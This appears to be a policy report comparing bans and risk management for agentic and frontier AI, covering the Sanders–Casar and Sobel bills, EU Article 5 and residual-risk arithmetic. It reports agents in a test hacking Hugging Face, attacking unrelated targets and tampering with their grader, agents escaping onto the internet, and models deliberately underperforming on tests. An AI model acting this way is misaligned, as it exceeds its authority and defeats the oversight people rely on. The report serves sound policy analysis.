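# Banning or Managing Agentic and Frontier AI: The Policy Choice and the Arguments

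## Agents, frontier models and the two policy options

Governments, and organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI), can respond to AI systems that might do serious harm in two broad ways. They can ban a class of systems, or they can allow it, reduce the risk as far as they know how, and decide whether to accept the risk that remains. The debate is mostly about two kinds of system. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, usually through software tools, with limited human direction. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who favour a ban mostly fear a loss of control, meaning that nobody can correct or stop an AI system any longer. People who favour managing the risk tend to think that a ban would fail, give up too much that is useful, or both.

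### From chatbot to agent

A language model is a program that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. By itself, it only takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window. Suppose someone planning a weekend in Porto types in the dates and a budget of 600 euros. The model returns an itinerary with a flight, a hotel near the river and somewhere to eat on Saturday night, but the traveller still has to open the airline's website and pay.

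Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, use trip planning to distinguish such a system from an agent, which also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other plans. Both can use exactly the same model, and the software around the model turns it into an agent. The developer gives it a goal (book this trip for under 600 euros) instead of a question, and a set of tools, which are small programs for searching flights, reading a calendar or filling in a payment form. To use a tool, the model produces a request in an agreed format. A controlling program detects the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and feeds the whole text back to the model, which produces the next request. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the program hits a limit. Because a long job can produce more text than the model can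 take in at once, the developer usually adds a memory, often just a file of notes that the agent writes and rereads.

For the weekend in Porto, the agent might search for flights the first time round the loop and check the calendar the second. A meeting until five on Friday rules out the cheapest flight, so the agent picks a later one. It finds that the hotel now exceeds the budget, searches for another without being told to, pays for both bookings and saves the confirmation numbers in its notes. The traveller may well catch a mistake in the chatbot's itinerary before booking anything, but an agent that made the same mistake would already have bought a non-refundable ticket.

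The developer decides how much of this happens without the traveller. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the trip and uses the agent for occasional searches. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes over some of the steps. A consultant can comment on the work and pause it, but may be unable to take it over. An approver signs off on what the agent proposes, and an observer watches it work. The developer can use the same model and tools for all five.

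Writers use "agency" and "autonomy" loosely. In this report, agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals on its own, and autonomy, one component of agency, is how far it acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates the two more sharply, tying agency to what a system has the means to do. By that definition, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for approval has more agency but less autonomy. Under either definition, a regulator who wants to rein in agents can restrict at least their tools and their freedom to use those tools without approval.

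No agreed definition separates an agent from a chatbot with a search button. Singapore's government published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, the only formal one that Raji and Bashir could find. Its drafters conceded that there was no consensus on what an agent is, so they relied on common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a goal that the user sets. That description is adequate for guidance, but a criminal offence would need a more precise one, because much ordinary software has "some" independence.

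### Agency and capability

Calls to ban "dangerous AI" often conflate agency with capability, though a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Agency is a matter of degree. Frontier AI and superintelligence are levels of capability. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains, but the bills now before legislators define it in several other ways.

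| | Below the frontier | At the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | A small translation model on a phone | A leading model that answers one question at a time and has no tools |
| **High agency** | A booking agent on an old, cheap model that pays without asking | A team of agents on a leading model that writes and runs software for days |

A law against agents that act without approval would cover the whole bottom row, including the cheap booking agent, but not the frontier question-answerer. A law against training models above some level of capability would stop the next frontier model, even if its developer meant it only to answer questions, but would not cover the booking agent. It also would not cover agents running on existing frontier models unless it banned operating those models as well as training new ones.

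In practice the two scales are linked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents, so a model needs some capability before it can be an agent. Moving from the top right cell to the bottom right one can then take little work, because the loop and the tools are ordinary software that someone other than the model's developer can write. This is one reason some people who worry about agency also want to restrict capability. Others hope developers will build non-agentic AI, designed from the start to answer or predict without pursuing goals of its own.

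The meaning of "frontier" also changes over time, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. A legislator who wants to freeze the frontier therefore has to define it by something fixed, such as a named model or an amount of compute, the processing power used in training. Superintelligence is measured against human performance, which is a fixed standard, but nobody has yet had to apply that standard to a system in court.

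### What each instrument asks of a developer

Imagine a company halfway through training a new frontier model on the morning when a law covering that model takes effect.

A prohibition is a legal rule that forbids developing, deploying or operating a class of systems, whatever safeguards the developer offers. A company whose model belongs to that class must permanently stop the forbidden activity, regardless of its test results and security plans. Its lawyers can argue only that the model falls outside the class, so the drafters' definition of the class is very important.

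A conditional prohibition starts out the same as a permanent one, but it ends once stated conditions are met. The best-known example is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour. Such a ban gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, since the results might help to lift it. But the one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would certify that scientists agree, or how many dissenters would be enough to rule out a consensus.

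A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when a decision is made. The company suspends its training run and keeps the half-finished model. A halt with a set date ends then even if nobody has learned anything more about safety. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises an American bill that includes the other kind of halt. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

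Under licensing, a company needs permission to do the work. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, calls for requiring approval before development and again before release. At each stage, the company would have to guarantee that the system is controllable and safe. Our company would have to apply and, unless the law exempted work already under way, stop until it received a decision.

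Under risk management, the training run continues, but the company must repeatedly identify, estimate and reduce risks, monitor the system, and decide whether the residual risk, which is what remains after all the safeguards, is acceptable. It decides this using an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance. At the start, the company must provide a risk assessment and perhaps give outside testers access, though it may have to do less than that. In a written answer that UK Parliament published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Wood of Anfield, replying for the government, described an approach in which existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use, a stage that a developer still training its model has not reached.

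These instruments differ most when nobody knows whether a system is safe, which is usually the case for frontier models. If the evidence is inconclusive, a licensing authority refuses the licence and the work stops, whereas under most forms of risk management the work continues until someone finds a reason to stop it. The labels can mislead, because a licence with an impossible standard of proof is effectively a ban, and a risk management rule with a strict enough acceptance criterion will also lead to a refusal.

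### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The first proposal of this kind to reach a wide public was a moratorium. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for a pause.

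The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explains that the institute did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. The pause was defined by capability, so it did not cover an agent running on GPT-4 itself. Much of the letter proposes managing risk through new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, audits, and liability for harm. The pause was meant to allow time for these measures.

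The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks they were right, because nobody could have used the time. He argues that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about later models that were. That is a fair point about technical research, but it has less force against the other half of the letter, since a government can set up a regulator or an auditing profession without waiting for more dangerous models to study.

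Over the next two years the demands became stricter. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a public letter on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition with no end date, as building on such letters. The newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories to the statement, including five Nobel laureates, and the total has since passed 134,000. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, a question Lord Hunt of Kings Heath put to the government (Hansard, 2026).

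In the summer of 2026, during a test that OpenAI was running, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they also tried to get into the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and says the company took nearly two weeks to notice. It also holds OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to their earlier promises of what amounts to a self-imposed moratorium, under which each company would halt or delay work if a model outran its safeguards.

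Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nine days after the announcement, Amodei published his call for slower progress in capabilities, which he distinguished from a halt. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that xAI founder Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff the company was considering slowing down.

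People who agreed on slowing AI development still disagreed about stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race with China allowed. Lifland expects safety to take many years, far more than the American lead over China would cover, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

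### Who has to choose

Legislatures can write any of these instruments into law, but only for their own territory. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses had asked the prime minister to back it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Without its support the bill has poor prospects, since bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). In the same month, Sobel also presented a report as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) asks for a single AI regulator and proportionate rules aimed at the riskiest uses. These proposals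 are compatible with his bill, since a country can ban superintelligence and still regulate less capable AI.

A national ban does not bind laboratories abroad, so states also face the choice between banning and managing AI when they deal with each other. Aguirre's institute recounts that at the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Days later, the United States and China agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), though a dialogue does not commit either side to any limit.

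The third group, organisations with computer networks, is much larger and has already had to decide whether to let agents in. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) describes American banks that block outside agents from customer accounts, even when the customer has shared the login details, while exploring ways to grant controlled access. Some banks are also tightening controls on their own agents but keeping them in service, according to Reuters's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that other companies have reduced their agents' autonomy. These are all decisions about agency, and a bank that blocks a customer's agent does so regardless of how new or capable the underlying model is.

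## What proposed bans would forbid and where they draw the line

A legislature that wants to ban AI systems has to define in advance which ones it means, in terms that a prosecutor can prove in court. Drafters have tried four kinds of test: how capable the system is overall, whether it has a particular trait that they treat as a warning sign, whether its developer used more than a set amount of compute to train it, and what somebody does with it.

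A developer's records show how much compute it used, and witnesses can describe how a system was used. Capability and warning traits are harder to establish because someone has to infer them from tests, and the result depends on which tests they chose and how hard they tried. But the criteria that are easiest to apply are also the least closely tied to the danger. A compute limit stops large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones, and a ban on uses applies only once the system exists. The two bills now before legislators therefore combine several criteria.

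### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Its permanent ban depends on what a system can do. In the summary they released about three weeks earlier, a system counts as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

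The bill they introduced appears to be narrower than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026) also uses "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". That report came from the Associated Press, which saw the bill first.

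The change matters because a ban on systems that match humans would cover artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that AGI is the level at which AI would equal human reasoning, and that people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond it. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, thought might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The ban described in the early summary might therefore have covered that model, while the later wording would give OpenAI a decent defence, at least against this part of the bill.

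The second test is a list of warning traits. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Any one of these traits makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even if the company deploys it only in-house. A system can have one of them and still be far below human performance at most other things, so this part of the bill would probably cover many more systems than the ban on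 superintelligence itself.

The third test, compute, applies to the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI. According to Stan, the sponsors define advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, it would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the pause would apply.

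The number is somewhat arbitrary. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for a much milder purpose. It presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose systemic risks and gives their developers extra duties. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the legislative summaries at Congress Docket. The bill also makes agency part of its definition of superintelligence, which includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance.

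The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires evidence that advanced AI has become safer. An administration could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and writing lax rules, or leave it in force for years by not filling them. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department, a form of licence, to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

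The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

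Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Others who worry about superintelligence were less supportive. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but preferred "a more measured approach".

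The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. Such a bill would more or less keep the first of the six traits and drop the rest.

### The British bill and its second reading

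Alex Sobel's bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence by its power over the British state, not by comparison with human ability. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, describes a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes a nearly identical definition from the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026.

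This is closer to what people fear than any score on a reasoning test. It is also very hard to establish in advance, because the most convincing evidence that a system can defeat the police would be that it had already done so. The draft therefore regulates three kinds of precursor, each with a different severity.

The proposal would only require monitoring of resources, starting with compute. The government would designate large suppliers, which would have to record who receives compute, how much, and for what purpose. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report if it suspected a customer of using compute to commit an offence.

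The draft next lists four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Agency is part of the test, because a system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction of the important steps. A hacking tool that works only under close direction would not count. Ministers would have to write rules to stop developers from improving these skills, for instance by requiring them to filter the training data and avoid rewarding such behaviour in training.

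The draft is harshest on automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally pursues it would commit a crime with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. The offence covers AI that does a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy", meaning that it influences the aims or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A laboratory could try to stay legal by having a researcher sign off on every stage. Under ControlAI's definition of skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the definition of automated research has no such wording. A court might still refuse to count perfunctory approval, but the drafters could easily have made that certain.

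The draft's main offence is developing superintelligence, or helping to, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the risk. The draft treats safeguards very differently from a risk-management approach. A developer accused of deliberate development could not plead that it was following a code of practice or that it expected the work to be beneficial. In deciding whether someone was reckless, a court could give credit for extra precautions against creating a superintelligence at all. Precautions meant to manage one after it existed could help only at sentencing. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would have to order the forfeiture of the model, data, code and hardware involved, and normally their destruction.

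Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 members of both houses wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, Stan reported. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. In an article arguing for the bill, Sobel cites a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but they support ControlAI's call for "binding regulations" on the most powerful AI, which someone could support without wanting a ban.

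On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

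Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech but no guaranteed time for later stages. Its second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principle, was due on Friday 13 November 2026. Ten Minute Rule bills usually wait behind others on Fridays, and a single MP can block one that has not been debated by objecting when time runs out.

The Commons does not appear to have debated Sobel's bill. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described an upcoming debate as the first of its kind. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had planned to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement in an evening debate on 26 October, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. Such a debate can make a minister answer in public,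 but it cannot enact a ban. Sobel's bill has not become law.

Sobel has also argued for an amendment that would give the government an AI "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system would have to be capable of all three, which is a stricter definition than the bill's. Sobel has therefore backed two legal definitions of superintelligence that cover different systems.

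### A conditional ban, red lines and forbidden uses

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a much higher threshold than either bill. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed most people at most tasks would fall far short of that threshold but might well be illegal under the Sanders and Casar bill. Signatories to the statement could therefore oppose the bill without contradicting themselves.

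The statement calls for a ban "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but governments would not be obliged to lift it once both conditions were met. The ban would stay if researchers solved every technical problem and the public still did not want superintelligence, because the second condition is about consent, which safety research cannot directly secure.

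The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. It leaves the specific bans to governments and does not commit its signatories to a particular list, but the organisers' examples include both uses and behaviours. Giving an AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons is a use, which a person chooses. A system that copies itself without permission, or that nobody can shut down, is behaving in a forbidden way whatever its owner intended. A ban on a use can be addressed to the user, but a ban on a behaviour has to be addressed to the developer, who may not have known that the system would do it. The deadline is now weeks away, and President Trump still rejects any international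 scheme to govern AI.

Bans on particular uses are the only kind of ban that a major jurisdiction already enforces against AI in general. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI for practices that include manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, exploiting their age, disability or poverty, and scoring them on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes. Fines go up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

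Lawyers can apply Article 5 of the EU AI Act because it bans particular uses of AI. Whether an employer used software to read its staff's emotions, for example, is an ordinary question of fact, and the answer does not depend on how intelligent the software is. But because Article 5 restricts only uses, it does little about loss of control. It does not stop anyone from training a model, however capable. When agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, nobody had put them to a forbidden use.

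### Four systems that strain the definitions

If a model outdoes every living mathematician but cannot fold a shirt, its physical limits probably do not help its developer, because the American definition concerns cognitive performance and folding shirts is arguably not cognitive. It is harder to decide how to count the areas in which the model exceeds humans. If mathematics is one domain alongside others such as law, medicine and teaching, the model beats people in only one domain and is legal. If a prosecutor instead counts tasks, and lists a few hundred kinds of proof and calculation, the same model might exceed humans in "most" of them.

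A definition that compares AI with humans must also specify which humans. Frontier models outperform an average adult on a wide range of written tasks, but they outperform the best specialist on far fewer of them. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify how to count tasks or which humans to compare models with. The Statement on Superintelligence settles the second point by specifying "all humans". Under the British definition, mathematical ability would matter only if the model could use it to do something like break the codes that protect military communications.

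A capability ban relies on tests, so a model that deceived its testers by deliberately doing badly could appear to fall below the line. The American list of traits deals with this better, since the capacity to deceive humans is itself enough for a ban. Taken literally, though, that trait would cover almost any chatbot, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. The worry is a tendency to deceive unprompted, which a careful statute would have to separate from the ability to lie on request. In the British draft, deceiving a tester does not obviously count as a precursor skill, because manipulation there means getting people to do something seriously harmful. But courts would have to consider whether a developer ignored warnings or test results, so a company that noticed the deception and carried on would look more reckless.

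Both bills are also hard to apply to teams of agents, because their definitions refer to "an" AI system, and a thousand agents might together do what none of them could do alone. If one company runs all the agents under one controlling program, a court could reasonably treat the team as a single system. If the agents belong to different companies and cooperate over the internet, it is much less clear what the system is or who developed it. The American summary may help prosecutors here, since its second definition refers to "AI systems", in the plural, that could disempower humanity. A compute threshold does not help, because it measures the computation used to train each model. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows, and ten small models below the threshold are still below it when they work together.

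The last case is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can download, run and retrain it. Suppose the model is legal when it is released, and a stranger later retrains it into an illegal one. The American summary covers systems that someone can "easily" modify into superintelligence, so the original release would be illegal if the later change was easy enough. But "easily" might mean cheaply, quickly or without special skill, and a developer cannot know what strangers will find easy a year later. The American bill also forbids possession of a system with a precursor trait, so everyone who keeps a copy of the altered model could be breaking the law. The British draft has no offence of mere possession, and it punishes people who operate a superintelligence only if they do so intentionally. It lets a court order the forfeiture of copies after a conviction,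 though a British court can do little about copies abroad. Retraining usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a compute threshold would cover the altered model only if the law counted the original training and the retraining together.

The British definition deals with the first case better than the American one, and the American traits deal with the second better than the British skills, but neither bill deals well with the team of agents with several owners. I don't expect better wording alone to solve that problem, because such a team does not divide neatly into systems and developers.

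### Whether the American bill bans systems already in use

Reason's main objection is that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies are developing and selling now. Schlangen's evidence comes largely from the bill's sponsors, who warned in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The first is one of the bill's listed traits, and the second closely matches another. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether this doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate"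 research, and that criterion has no such qualifier.

The sponsors could reply that the trait refers to automating the whole research process, and that today's models automate only parts of it. That reading is possible, but it fits poorly with their own press release and doesn't address hacking or the words "greatly accelerate".

They could also point out that a company might keep a model with a forbidden trait by removing the offending skill. Their summary distinguishes between removing dangerous capabilities and destroying superintelligence, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. How well removing a skill would work is uncertain, because skills overlap. A model very good at finding and fixing faults in software already has much of what it needs to exploit them. ControlAI's drafters recognised this difficulty and would require ministers to regulate capabilities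 that can spill over into the forbidden skills, including through "shared techniques".

The better reply is to accept the point. Sanders and Casar think the companies are already losing control of their models, so a ban that spared every existing model would defeat its purpose. Schlangen's other objection, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weak on its own, because the law already forbids people to keep explosives without a licence even if the explosives have caused no harm.

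Accepting the point creates a political problem, though, because voters and legislators who like the idea of banning superintelligence would have to be told that the bill also bans much of today's frontier AI. A fair version would also give companies and their customers time to comply. Casar's skinny bill would have the same problem, because the sponsors already attribute the trait it singles out to current models. Congress could replace "greatly" with a number, such as a doubling in the pace of progress, which would give developers a clearer idea of whether the ban covered them. But in a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove an estimate like METR's beyond reasonable doubt.

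## How risk management treats the risk that remains

Risk management requires someone to judge how dangerous each AI system is, and to judge it again whenever the system changes, whereas a government that bans a class of systems only has to decide whether a system belongs to that class. The method comes from older industries such as chemical manufacturing, and developers and governments are now trying to apply it to AI agents.

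### One agent, step by step

Suppose a company wants an agent to make about 200,000 payments a year to its suppliers. The agent would read each invoice, match it to an order and send the money.

The company first lists the hazards. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose the Agentic Risk and Capability framework for doing this. Staff describe each risk by naming a part or ability of the system, a way it could fail, and the harm that would follow. The agent itself can go wrong, an outsider can manipulate it, or one of its tools can malfunction. One entry for the payment agent might be that a faulty banking tool reports a failed payment when the money has gone, so the agent pays twice. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that research or real cases support. This makes the list manageable but tends to leave out risks that nobody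 has yet seen or studied.

Next the company estimates how likely and how severe each failure is. In trials, the agent takes an unauthorised action, such as making a payment without authority, in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. At 200,000 tasks a year, that makes 200 such actions. Most would be small and recoverable, but a few might not be.

The company then adds safeguards. The payment software blocks large sums and unfamiliar accounts, which stops 90% of the unauthorised actions and leaves 20. An employee has to approve each payment the software lets through, and catches 80% of the bad ones. The company therefore estimates the residual risk at four unauthorised actions a year.

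Before the trials, the company had decided to accept no more than ten unauthorised payments a year. The estimate is four, so it deploys the agent. If the estimate had been 14, the company would have had to add safeguards, give the agent a smaller job or drop the project. Setting the limit early matters because managers who have already paid for the agent will be tempted to accept 14.

After deployment, the company counts what goes wrong and compares it with the forecast. It also goes back to the first step whenever it gives the agent a new tool or replaces the underlying model.

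OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole runs of actions as well as single steps. It then restored limited access. Risk management is supposed to work this way, but here it depended on the first failures being mild enough to learn from.

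### Safeguards that fail together

The company got from 200 unauthorised actions to four by multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates. 10% of 20% is 2%, and 2% of 200 is four. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, so that an action that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

But suppose the payment software and the employee both consult the same list of approved suppliers, and the list is out of date. Both will then approve a payment to a supplier that the company dropped last year. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a common cause defeats both safeguards in 5% of cases, 10 of the 200 unauthorised actions get through. The safeguards still miss 2% of the other 190, or 3.8. The residual is therefore about 13.8 a year, more than three times the first estimate and above the company's limit of ten.

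In general, if an agent does N tasks and takes an unauthorised action in a share p of them, if the two safeguards stop shares a and b, and if a common cause defeats both in a share c of cases, then

residual = N × p × [(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − b) + c].

When c is larger than the product of the other two failure rates, it accounts for most of the remaining failures. Here, ten of the 13.8 remaining actions come from the common cause, so more safeguards of the same kind would hardly help. A third check that caught 90% of what the first two missed, but used the same supplier list, would only bring the total down to about 10.4. Reducing the common cause from 5% of cases to 1% would bring it down to about 6 without any new check.

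The figures are invented, and nobody knows the right value of c for a real agent. But a company that simply multiplies its failure rates assumes that c is zero, the most favourable value it could choose. That assumption is often implausible for AI agents. An employee who knows that software has already screened a payment may check it less carefully, and a developer that checks an agent's work with a copy of the same model should expect the copy to miss some of the same errors.

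Monitoring can correct this mistake, at least for the payment agent. If the true rate were four errors a year and the errors were unrelated, the chance of 14 or more in a year would be less than 1 in 10,000. The company would soon realise that its estimate was wrong, at the cost of some misdirected money.

### How much risk industrial regulators tolerate

A limit of ten bad payments a year is a business decision, but some regulators have published limits for risks that may kill people. The best known come from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains these limits, which sort risks into three bands by one person's chance of being killed in a year.

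| Band | Annual chance of death | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth |
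| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep the existing precautions working |

The executive treats these figures as guidelines, not legal limits. It is stricter about risks to the public than about risks to workers because workers have at least agreed to the job and are paid for it.

A simple pass mark has no middle band. If the limit is ten, a company with a residual risk of four has passed and can stop. Under the British rule, it would still have to install a cheap safeguard that cut the risk to two, unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

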